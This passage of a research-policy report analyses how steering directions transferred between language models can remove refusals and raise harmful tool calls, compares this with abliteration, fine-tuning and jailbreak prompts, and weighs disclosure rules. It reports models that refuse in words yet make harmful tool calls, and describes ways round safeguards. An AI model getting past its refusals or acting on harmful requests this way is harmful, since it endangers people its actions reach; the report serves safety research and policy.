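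Before PRISM, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reported that learned maps could transfer interventions that affect refusals and interventions that remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). PRISM extends the test to a recipient model with 70 billion parameters and to a different kind of harm.

### Counting harmful tool calls

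The studies in the previous two sections tested whether a model answered harmful requests in words. PRISM concerns models that can also act through tools their developer gives them, for example to change a record or send a message. The model uses a tool by writing a structured command known as a tool call. A model can refuse in words and still make the tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the example of a model that won't describe how to access patient records but requests those records when it has a suitable tool.

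Bonás and colleagues therefore count a response as harmful if it contains a valid tool call that would have real consequences and advance the harmful request, even if the response also contains a refusal. Calls that only look up information don't count, so their rule would probably miss the patient-records example.

In one scenario, a user asked for a filter that excludes job candidates who attended public schools or live in low-income neighbourhoods. The unaltered Ministral 14B model refused, but it proposed a working filter with either the native or the transferred intervention. Most readers would consider such filtering workplace misconduct, and results on requests like this are a poor predictor of how a model would handle questions about weapons.

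The scenarios come from *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of 30 models. PRISM's final test used 40 of these scenarios in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, with four sampled answers per scenario in each language. Each condition therefore has 800 responses but far fewer independent cases, because the 40 scenarios fall into 19 groups of related requests. The margins of error account for this grouping. The researchers had already seen earlier results on the same scenarios, so the final figures are not a fresh replication.

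The main test records proposed tool calls without carrying them out. A second benchmark, SODA, runs the tools in simulated environments, but the researchers used it only on the three smaller donor models. Adding a donor's own direction raised the share of SODA tasks with a completed harmful action from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen and from 33.3% to 49.5% in Ministral. The increase in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. More proposed calls can therefore lead to more harmful actions, but the study didn't test this in the recipient models.

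### Transferred and native results

Bonás and colleagues found a direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful requests that often led to harmful calls with its activations on harmful requests that rarely did. Adding this direction should make harmful calls more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer. They learned the map between donor and recipient from about 1,000 harmless inputs. As in the MATCHA experiments, they chose the intervention's strength by testing it on the recipient with a separate set of harmful requests. They rejected any strength that lowered the model's score on ordinary tool tasks by more than 5 percentage points.

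In the test of whether interventions increased harmful calls, every model had a standing instruction to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses with a harmful call before any intervention, and the rise in percentage points afterwards.

| Recipient | Donor | Before | Rise, transferred | Rise, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.00 | 76.01 | 0.88 |
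| Ministral-3-14B | Ministral-3-8B | 0.75 | 3.62 | 7.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.38 | 27.50 | 76.82 |

These interventions did little damage to ordinary tool use. On 914 harmless tasks, the largest loss was 2.19 points, in Qwen after the transfer.

The researchers chose each strength separately, so the columns don't always compare interventions of equal strength. The two strengths were equal in Ministral, but in Llama the native intervention was twice as strong as the transferred one. That accounts for only part of its lead, because at equal strength the native direction still raised harmful calls by 45.75 points, compared with 27.50 for the transferred one.

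A person running a private copy of a model can also delete the instruction to refuse. Without that instruction, the unaltered Llama model made harmful calls in 48% of responses, compared with 32% when it had both the instruction and the transferred direction. Deleting the instruction also did more than transfer in Ministral (19% against 4%). The transferred direction did more only in Qwen, where the unaltered model made harmful calls in 1% of responses without the instruction.

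### Why the native intervention failed in Qwen

The Qwen result is the most striking evidence for transfer. The model made harmful calls in 605 of 796 labelled responses after the transfer, compared with 7 of 800 after the native intervention. If that gap reflected a general advantage, a donor model could be used to remove refusals from models that resist direct methods.

A more likely explanation is that there was very little data for the native method, which compares harmful calls with other responses. The recipient, the 27-billion-parameter model, rarely made harmful calls when unaltered. In the 340 responses that the researchers used as a baseline for choosing how strongly to reduce harmful calls, it made none of the kind they were counting. They don't report how many harmful calls it made on the scenarios from which they derived its native direction, and they don't suggest a lack of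 harmful calls as the cause.

The donor also had few examples, which complicates this explanation. It made harmful calls in only 28 of 700 responses on those scenarios, yet the direction derived using those 28 raised its own rate of harmful calls by 76.51 points. Scarcity could still explain the failure if the recipient had far fewer than 28 examples, or if its examples all came from one or two scenarios.

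A control experiment gives the scarcity explanation some support. Bonás and colleagues derived another direction from the recipient's own activations, based on how often it responded to a harmful request with any tool call, including harmless look-ups. These calls are always at least as common as harmful ones. This direction raised harmful calls by 19 points, so the recipient's activations contained something a native method could use. However, the control direction was applied at the same strength as the transferred one, and scores on ordinary tool tasks fell by 8 points.

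A badly chosen layer can't explain the difference between the two interventions, because both acted on the same layer. Strength is harder to rule out, because the transferred direction was applied at twice the strength of the native one, and the final test didn't include the native direction at the higher strength. But the selection procedure covered that strength for both directions, and would have selected it for the native one if the benefit had been clearly larger and the damage acceptable.

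One possible remedy needs no donor. A compressed copy of a model, which stores its weights less precisely, can behave less safely than the original. The compressed Qwen 9B made harmful calls in 8% of responses, compared with 4% for the original. Bonás and colleagues used the copy's behaviour to decide which of the original's activations to compare, and the resulting direction worked about as well as the native one. They didn't try this on the 27-billion-parameter model.

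They also didn't try the usual native method from the 2024 refusal-direction paper, which compares harmful requests with harmless ones and doesn't require the model ever to comply. The figures of 76.01 and 0.88 therefore compare transfer with only one native method, on the kind of model least suited to that method.

### A direction from shuffled labels

The Llama results also raise doubt about what the directions represent. As a control, Bonás and colleagues shuffled the records of which scenarios had led to harmful calls and derived a direction from them. If the correct records mattered, this direction should have had little effect. In Llama it raised harmful calls by 46.50 points, much more than the transferred direction (27.50) and slightly more than the native direction at the same strength.

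Three random directions of the same strength changed Llama's rate by at most half a point, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. Shuffled records also did not increase harmful calls in the other two recipients, and they lowered Qwen's score on ordinary tool tasks by 25 points. The researchers used only one shuffle per model, so the Llama shuffle may have resembled the right answer by chance. Repeating the test with many shuffles would show whether it did.

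Much of the effect could also come from a general readiness to use tools when faced with a harmful request. In Llama, the direction based on any tool call raised harmful calls by 41.38 points. In all three donors, the direction based on any call had a similarity above 0.99 to the one based on harmful calls, where 1 means the same direction. Both directions came from harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that the same direction governs tool use on harmless tasks.

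The distinction may matter little for misuse, since a model that acts on harmful requests is dangerous whatever the direction represents. It matters more for judging transfer, because if a direction from scrambled data can outperform the donor's direction, the Llama result is weak evidence that the donor supplied specific knowledge about harm.

As with MATCHA, a more faithful map did not necessarily have more effect on behaviour. To build each map, the researchers compressed the donor's activations to their main patterns. In Qwen, those patterns retained only 24% of the donor's direction, measured by squared length, yet the effect was by far the largest. In Ministral, they retained 59%, and the effect was the smallest.

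### Disagreement between the judges

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified calls as harmful or not. To check its classifications, Bonás and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5, judge every potentially harmful call from both the unaltered Llama and Llama with the transferred direction. Their verdicts differed on 561 of 952 responses, or 59%. The table shows how the measured effect of transfer, in percentage points, depends on the judge.

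| Judge | Rise when the direction was added | Fall when it was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30.00 | 38.62 |
| DeepSeek | 27.50 | 35.15 |
| Grok | 11.38 | 12.38 |

All three judges' labels showed a change in the expected direction, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of DeepSeek's labels. Its size is much less certain. Grok's labels were stricter throughout and would probably have lowered the native figure too, but this complete check didn't cover the native intervention.

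The researchers acknowledge that no human labelled any of the responses. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 answers when they chose a judge for JailbreakBench, and a similar exercise here would have shown whether Claude or Grok was closer to human judgement. *Lumen-bench* included 83 cases for calibration against human judgement, all in Portuguese.

The disagreement matters less for Qwen because the gap between its transferred and native results is very large. But the evidence for Qwen is also limited, since the other judges reviewed only 13 of its responses. They disagreed on two, and DeepSeek agreed with them on the other 11.

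### Reversing the intervention

Subtracting the transferred direction instead of adding it can make a model safer. When Bonás and colleagues did this, harmful calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral and 35.15 in Llama. They left out the instruction to refuse so that there would be more harmful calls to prevent. Qwen still made so few harmful calls that the procedure selected no intervention, so the study can't show whether subtracting the direction would work in that model.

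The table gives the percentage of responses with a harmful call. Its last column shows the unaltered models with the instruction to refuse.

| Recipient | Unaltered | Transferred direction reversed | Native direction reversed | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.57 | 10.88 | 16.00 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.36 | 13.02 | 18.25 | 4.38 |

The PRISM study gives only weak evidence that transfer works better than the native intervention. In Ministral, the transferred direction was four times as strong as the native one, and at equal strength the native one reduced harmful calls slightly more. In Llama, the strengths were equal and transfer led by about 5 points, which is only slightly more than the margin of error.

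The instruction alone prevented more harmful calls than either intervention. A company would add the instruction first, so a reversed direction should be judged by whether it helps further. Bonás and colleagues tested this combination only in the smaller Llama model, using that model's own direction. With the instruction alone, the model made harmful calls in 54% of responses. Reversing the direction as well reduced this to 17%. An intervention may therefore be most useful in models that follow such instructions poorly.

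### The release and the ethics statement

The November version of the abstract presents PRISM mainly as a way to expose and reduce harmful tool use. It gives a figure for a reduction in Arabic but not for the 76-point rise in Qwen. Bonás and colleagues are more direct in the ethics statement, where they write that the work concerns a dual-use failure and that activation interventions can "causally increase unsafe tool-action rates". They add that they used simulated tools and that no generated action changed a real account or outside system.

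These precautions protected other people during the experiments, but the statement includes less about what readers might do afterwards. It doesn't compare the risk of misuse with that of existing methods, though Arditi and colleagues and the Command-V team did so in their papers. It also doesn't mention any warning to Alibaba, Mistral or Meta, whose models the study altered.

Bonás and colleagues say they release all their experimental code and supporting artefacts, along with a website for browsing the recorded responses. Their task supplement contains the scenarios, the tool descriptions in each language and the judge's instructions. They say they do not release "model weights or an executable attack service". This is consistent with their description of the release, but it withholds little that someone would need for misuse, because anyone can download the original weights and the code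 covers the experiments.

The statement doesn't mention the fitted directions, which would be the easiest material to reuse. The direction for Qwen 9B is only 16 kilobytes, so a release could leave out all model weights and still include everything needed to alter a public model. Withholding the directions would at least make readers derive them again, which takes suitable hardware and thousands of model responses.

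Publishing the harmful requests is easier to defend, because it lets other researchers check the results, and requests to misuse imaginary office software teach a wrongdoer very little. Cristofano withheld his requests, but *Lumen-bench* had already made its dataset, translations and standing instructions public.

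## Does transfer make misuse easier than earlier methods did?

Transfer is rarely the easiest way to stop an open-weight model from refusing. It requires the model's weights, and someone who has those can usually remove the refusals directly. Transfer would add to the risk mainly if it worked on models where direct removal works poorly, or if it led to better attacks on closed models, and there is little evidence for either.

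### The methods compared

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested several automated programs that remove refusals directly, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The fastest took about two minutes per model and the slowest just under two hours. The effect on a model's score in school mathematics ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

The table sets direct removal and transfer beside the other ways round a refusal. The skill ratings are rough judgements.

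| Method | Access needed | Skill | Cost per model | Reaches closed models? | Damage to abilities | Possibility of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak prompt | Text only | Low | A few tries | Yes | None to the model, but answers can get worse | A host can block known prompts |
| Automated jailbreak strings (2023) | An open model to make a string, text only to use it | High to build the search, low to copy a string | One search can serve several models | Yes, with very uneven success | As above | A host can block known strings, but not all new ones |
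| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a host's training service | Moderate | A few dollars to $200 | Only through such a service | Varies | A host can screen the training data or close the service |
| Direct removal (abliteration) | Weights | Low with automated programs | Two minutes to just under two hours | No | Usually small, sometimes large | None for copies already downloaded |
| Transfer | The recipient's weights, and a donor or its recorded activations | High | Depends on how many donors the user tries | No | Usually small, sometimes large | None for copies already downloaded |
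| Downloading an altered model | The altered file | Very low | Nothing | No | Depends on how its maker altered it | A site can remove the file, but copies remain |

Transfer resembles direct removal in most respects, but it takes more skill and requires a second model as a donor. Anyone who can transfer an intervention already has the access needed to remove the target model's refusals directly. The automatically generated jailbreak strings of 2023, by contrast, gave outsiders a new ability. They couldn't run the search on ChatGPT itself because they had no access to its weights, but they could generate strings on an open model and then use them on ChatGPT.

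Jailbreak prompts do not change a model's weights, but they can still make its answers worse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the model's answers. This gives a person with the weights some reason to prefer removing refusals directly, although Young's results show that direct removal can also reduce a model's ability.

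### When transfer would save time

A simple calculation shows when transfer would save time for someone who alters many models. Suppose direct removal takes *c* hours per model. Transfer takes *F* hours once, to choose a donor, work out the change there and set up the software, plus *t* hours for each recipient, to learn the map and test the result. For *n* models, direct removal takes *nc* hours and transfer takes *F* + *nt*. Transfer is quicker only when *t* is smaller than *c* and *n* exceeds *F*/(*c* − *t*).

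Take *c* = 2, *t* = 1.5 and *F* = 20, all of them invented numbers. The break-even point is 20/0.5, or 40 models.

| Models altered | Hours, direct removal | Hours, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 170 |

The saving is 15% at 100 models and stays below 25% no matter how many models the person alters. Some people work on this scale. Orr found a Hugging Face account with 54 abliterated variants, though several may be versions of the same model.

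The break-even point depends heavily on *c*. If direct removal takes 1.6 hours, the break-even point rises to 200 models, and at 1.5 hours transfer never saves time. The invented figure of 2 hours favors transfer, since even the slowest runs that Young reports took slightly less. To beat a program that finishes in two minutes, transfer would have to learn its map and test the result in under two minutes.

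The calculation also leaves out failed transfers. If one in four fails, and a failure takes as long as a success, the average time per success rises from 1.5 hours to 2, and the saving disappears. Failures are likely, since the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in the MATCHA experiments ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on the pair of models.

Publication can reduce *F*, because later users can skip most of the preparation if researchers release a donor's refusal direction together with working software. If *F* fell to zero, transfer would save half an hour per model in this example, starting with the first. But once someone uploads an altered model, anyone who downloads it saves the whole two hours, whichever method its maker used. If 10,000 people download it, the half hour that transfer saved the maker averages less than a fifth of a second per person.

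### A model that resists direct removal

The calculation changes if direct removal fails on the model someone wants. In the example, transfer to a single recipient would then take 21.5 hours, which a determined person might accept.

Transfer may make misuse easier in the case of PRISM's Qwen recipient, because transfer worked on that model and the native intervention hardly did. But the native intervention was poorly suited to the model, so other direct removal methods may still work on it.

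Transfer also has to be compared with the easiest method that works on a given model. A model that still refused after abliteration might comply after fine-tuning or when given a jailbreak prompt. Transfer would make a model newly available for misuse only if all of these easier methods failed.

Some models could be hard to misuse because they lack the relevant knowledge, like those that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data without dual-use biology. Removing such a model's refusals, by any method, would not supply that knowledge.

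### Two views of the added risk

On one view, transfer adds almost nothing, because anyone with the weights already has easier means. In tests, Orr altered six models in under an hour in total, and Cristofano's transfers between families did no better than his own refined native method. The claim is less secure above 30 billion parameters, because Orr and Young tested no models larger than that. CTC Sentinel describes direct removal as uncertain for the largest models. Transfer is no better established for such models, since PRISM's largest recipient model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.

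The opposing view is that transfer research could matter later even if it adds little now. This view rests on three claims, some much better supported than others.

Transfer could make misuse easier by speeding up the removal of refusals from new models. Wang and colleagues calculated a Command-V map in six seconds, but that is only one step of the process. The possible gain is small in any case. Weidmann says he removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release, so a faster method could have saved him no more than that. An attacker could prepare the donor model in advance, but could calculate the map only after the release, because that requires the new model's activations. It is hard to think of a defence that a developer could build in the time saved.

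Another claim is that transfer could defeat defences built for one model. Young cites research on such defences, including work by Abu Shairah and colleagues on spreading refusal across more of an answer, and other research that found changing a model's internal representations protects it better than training refusals alone. A developer might hope these measures would make direct removal too difficult for most people.

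Whether transfer could get past a defence depends on what the defence changes. In the toy example, suppose B's developer makes the direction "left" hard to find, but B still relies on it to refuse. An attacker could then find it using a map from the undefended model A. If the developer instead trains B to refuse in a different way, even a perfect map won't help. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of training methods suggests that many defences would interfere with transfer in this way. The main transfer experiments don't test this, because they used ordinary releases of models such as Llama, Qwen and Ministral.

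The third claim, that transfer could eventually extend to closed models, would matter most if it were true. Outsiders can't apply a transferred edit to a closed model without its weights, so transfer could help them only indirectly.

Cristofano proposed studying a closed model's refusals from outside but left the work to future research. Such a study could help someone write better jailbreak prompts, and two related results make this plausible. The 2023 adversarial strings worked on hosted chatbots, and Angell and colleagues made prompts transfer better by training one open model to imitate another. Neither study tested whether knowing a refusal direction improves a prompt aimed at a closed model.

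### A failed transfer from a diffusion model

Transfer may also depend on how similar the two models' designs are. Most language models write from left to right, one word fragment at a time, but diffusion language models start with masked text and fill it in over several passes. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (December 2025), Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues adapted the 2024 refusal-direction method to three diffusion models.

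Direct removal worked well. In one model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it cut refusals from 97% of 100 harmful requests to none, as measured by a search for common refusal phrases. A separate classifier still rated 16% of the answers safe, so the fall in refusals slightly overstates the rise in harmful answers.

The researchers then applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Meta's Llama 3 8B, a conventional model. They found no measurable change in its refusals or the safety of its answers, and concluded that the direction is specific to diffusion models.

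A simpler explanation, at least as likely, is that the direction failed to transfer because the two models use different coordinates. Shnaidman and colleagues describe no step for mapping one model's coordinates onto the other's. In the toy example, copying A's direction unchanged into B also left B's refusals in place, although the two models refused in the same way. The LLaDA direction, found with English requests, did work on Chinese ones, where it cut refusals from 97% to 1%. This result fits both explanations, because neither the design nor the coordinates changed.

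Repeating the test with a learned map would help separate them. Testing transfer from the conventional model to the diffusion model would also be worthwhile, since Du and colleagues found that a refusal direction can transfer much better one way than the other. Failure in one pair of models is weak evidence that an unusual design protects a model from transfer.

Even if a diffusion model's design blocked transfer, its owner could not rely on that for protection, because direct removal worked. Direct removal needed only a few hundred prompts, fewer than the 1,000 or so that the Command-V and PRISM teams used to learn a map between models. The design did resist one older attack, as strings made with the 2023 search method lowered LLaDA's refusal rate only from 97% to 96%.

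### What removal gives the user

The harm from removing refusals depends on how much they blocked and how useful the answers are. In cybersecurity, some open models already refuse little. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, and the model never refused. But it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose.

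A user who does not state the purpose of a request may therefore gain little from removing GLM-5.2's refusals, whether by transfer or directly. CAISI did not test a version without refusals. It notes that open models are vulnerable to abliteration and describes its results as a lower bound, because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had much the same experience when it tested GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got round this.

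Refusals may matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, although it answered more of them than the US models that CAISI tested. But a beginner in a laboratory would need more than written answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help with the practical work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the separate safety classifiers that companies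 normally add.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

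This may be partly because the work is easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have been able to spot these mistakes.

The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing refusals. But if the models in the trial mostly cooperated, it suggests that a beginner who removed the refusals from a similar model would gain at most about as much as the AI group did. The gain from transfer would be smaller still, because the beginner could have removed the refusals directly.

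This reassurance applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models, and even for them it is uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since newer models, better tools and more practised users could change it.

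Open models have since caught up with those in the trial, at least on general tests. GPT-5, which participants could use for only the last two weeks of the trial, scores 150.0 on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is about level given the margins of error. Open models released after that are probably stronger than anything the participants used.

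The trial also differed from a real plot in ways that could make its results overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a wrongdoer would have to obtain. But a trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so might gain more from it than a beginner. Repeating the trial with a 2026 open model, with and without its refusals, would answer the question much more directly.

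### How far open models trail closed ones

The abilities of open models limit what transfer can unlock. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate that the lag was around three months.

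In AISI's separate tests of cyber abilities, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 a later open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

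The most recent figure is from 3 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 3 months |
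| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Model scores | About 3 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend, because the sources used different tests. The rise from AISI's range in July to Barry's in October could reflect a widening gap or just different tasks. The lag in overall ability has stayed at three or four months for about a year.

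Open models can also be much less capable than closed ones despite a short lag, because closed models may have improved a lot since they were at the same level. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5.

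The gap between open and closed models may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. It points to tighter US controls on access to advanced chips and new measures by American companies against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. It also cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the best closed model scores 65. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model could be consistent with these scores, since closed models could have improved a great deal in three months.

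Models that trail the frontier can still do damage. The two institutes judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if a person directed it and gave it a first foothold. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals may not have been much of an obstacle, since GLM-5.3's predecessor never refused similar tasks from CAISI.

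AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A few months is a short time to repair the software that companies and governments depend on. Transfer would shorten that period by at most an hour or two, which is the time it might save compared with removing a new model's refusals directly.

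## Which disclosure and access rules have been proposed, and would they work?

A publication rule can prevent only the harm that a publication would add. The transfer papers so far add little, because anyone able to use them could remove a model's refusals directly. Restricting them would not be worthwhile if it seriously hindered researchers or defenders. A later paper could add more harm, especially if it helped outsiders attack closed models, so a rule should also be judged by how well it would handle such a paper.

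### When publishing helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent the misuse. They set aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their method can help someone decide whether to publish but isn't enough on its own.

Some writers on disclosure consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most have enough skill to use a publication but not enough to have made the discovery themselves. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers release. An expert gains mainly from the idea, since they can write the code without help. A less skilled person needs the code, and someone who can't afford to train a model gains most from finished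 weights.

They consider whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people will look for a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

For ordinary software flaws, the answers to these questions favor disclosure, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand all over the world.

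Like the locks, downloaded weights can't all be repaired from one place. They are also harder to fix because a building's owner wants the lock to work, whereas a person who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them.

The table applies the questions to three kinds of flaw. The software entries follow Shevlane and Dafoe, and the others draw on the cases in earlier sections.

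| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak prompt for a hosted model | Refusal removal in a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often | Often, for handwritten prompts | Almost always, because direct methods are public |
| Can unskilled people use it? | Yes, if someone writes a tool | Yes, by copying text | Yes, with an automated program or an altered file, though transfer takes skill |
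| Is there a repair? | Usually, within weeks | A partial one | Only for later models |
| Can the repair reach everyone? | Mostly | Yes, because the host runs the model | No |

If these answers are right, a transfer paper gives little help to people who might repair the flaw or to people who might exploit it. But Shevlane and Dafoe would reject part of this reasoning. They think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than excuse a paper because it adds only a little to existing work or because another group would soon publish the same thing.

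Asking that question means treating the whole series of papers as one decision, which addresses the problem that each paper raises the baseline for the next. In 2024, asking it might have led researchers to show restraint in publishing on refusal directions. Beginners might then have waited longer for easy removal programs, although fine-tuning would still have removed refusals and developers would have learned later how fragile their safeguards were. By 2026 the programs were in wide use, and researchers could not withdraw them. The question is most useful at the start of a line of research, but that is also when it is hardest to see where the work will lead.

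Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply directly to refusal removal, which exploits a technical flaw. Their warning against borrowing conclusions from computer security still applies, including to Cristofano's use of the phrase "security by obscurity" to defend his paper.

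### Ethics statements and conference review

The least demanding proposal is for authors to describe the risks of their work. ICLR, the conference that accepted Command-V, requires all authors to read its Code of Ethics and acknowledge it when they submit a paper. It encourages them to add an ethics statement if the work raises concerns, such as "potentially harmful insights". ICLR describes the code as principles rather than prescriptive rules. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, allowed authors in its 2025 guidance to recommend ways to reduce the risks they describe. Its 2026 guidance has a heading for privacy and security, but the example there concerns personal data, not attacks on models.

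A third conference, NeurIPS, has a more relevant rule. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". It can investigate breaches of its ethics code even after publication, and the penalties include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions.

This rule fits the 2023 jailbreak paper well, because companies ran most of the affected chatbots. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control the copies and the people who do have no disclosure procedure. It is also unclear whether weak refusals count as a security vulnerability. The NeurIPS code doesn't mention refusal removal or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. None of the three conferences appears to have issued guidance specific to either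 subject in 2025 or 2026.

Two of the code's demands also conflict in this case. Authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct, but they should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. Anyone who can reproduce a transfer method's results can also use the method. The handbook partly resolves this conflict by letting authors submit code privately and requiring reviewers to keep it confidential, so reviewers could check a result without making the code public. But NeurIPS also says accepted papers should link to their code for other scientists, so anyone who wanted to keep it private would need an exception.

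Timing is a bigger weakness of conference rules. Command-V and its code were public months before the paper appeared at ICLR, and Cristofano posted his paper as a preprint, which doesn't require a conference's approval. A conference can refuse to present a paper that is already online, but it can't stop people from reading it. It can influence what authors post only if they want their work accepted and plan for that before posting.

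NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that it sends for ethics review, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the review. This confidentiality protects authors from unfair suspicion, but unless the review is published, the next team with a similar method can't see what the reviewers asked for. A yearly summary of reviewers' requests, without names, would help.

A government institute such as AISI could in principle advise authors before they post a preprint. It might know of unpublished attacks or defences that would change the decision to publish. Authors would have to volunteer, and for most transfer papers so far the sensible advice would have been to publish. Such advice would be most useful for a rare paper that threatened closed models.

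Ethics statements take almost no effort to write, so it is easy to justify keeping them. They would do more good if conferences asked for particular facts. PRISM's statement does not compare its risks with those of existing methods or mention a warning to developers. If conferences asked about both on a form, authors would at least have to consider them, and the answers might change what they released.

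### Withholding and staged release

Withholding part of a paper's material is appealing because researchers can still report the discovery. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) shows the difficulty with the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of the model, while others could not use it at all.

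Shevlane argues that technical knowledge can't be divided so that a reader learns only enough for the beneficial uses. Researchers also can't take information back once they have shared it, and recipients can pass it on.

For a transfer paper, the most useful things to withhold are the finished directions, maps and altered models, followed by the code. Harmful test prompts are the least useful to withhold because anyone can replace them, as Cristofano's case showed. Withholding finished material would exclude the least skilled readers, but they would lose little because they can already use an automated removal program or download an altered model. Withholding it would be much more useful if a paper made a new kind of attack possible.

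Staged release means publishing in steps and watching what happens after each one. OpenAI made it famous in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. At first it shared only smaller versions because it worried that people would mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI waited several months.

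The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI. In software, the delay gives the vendor time to write a fix. OpenAI had no fix to wait for and delayed to give people time to study the danger and prepare. Such a delay can be worthwhile if the researchers learn something that would change the next step.

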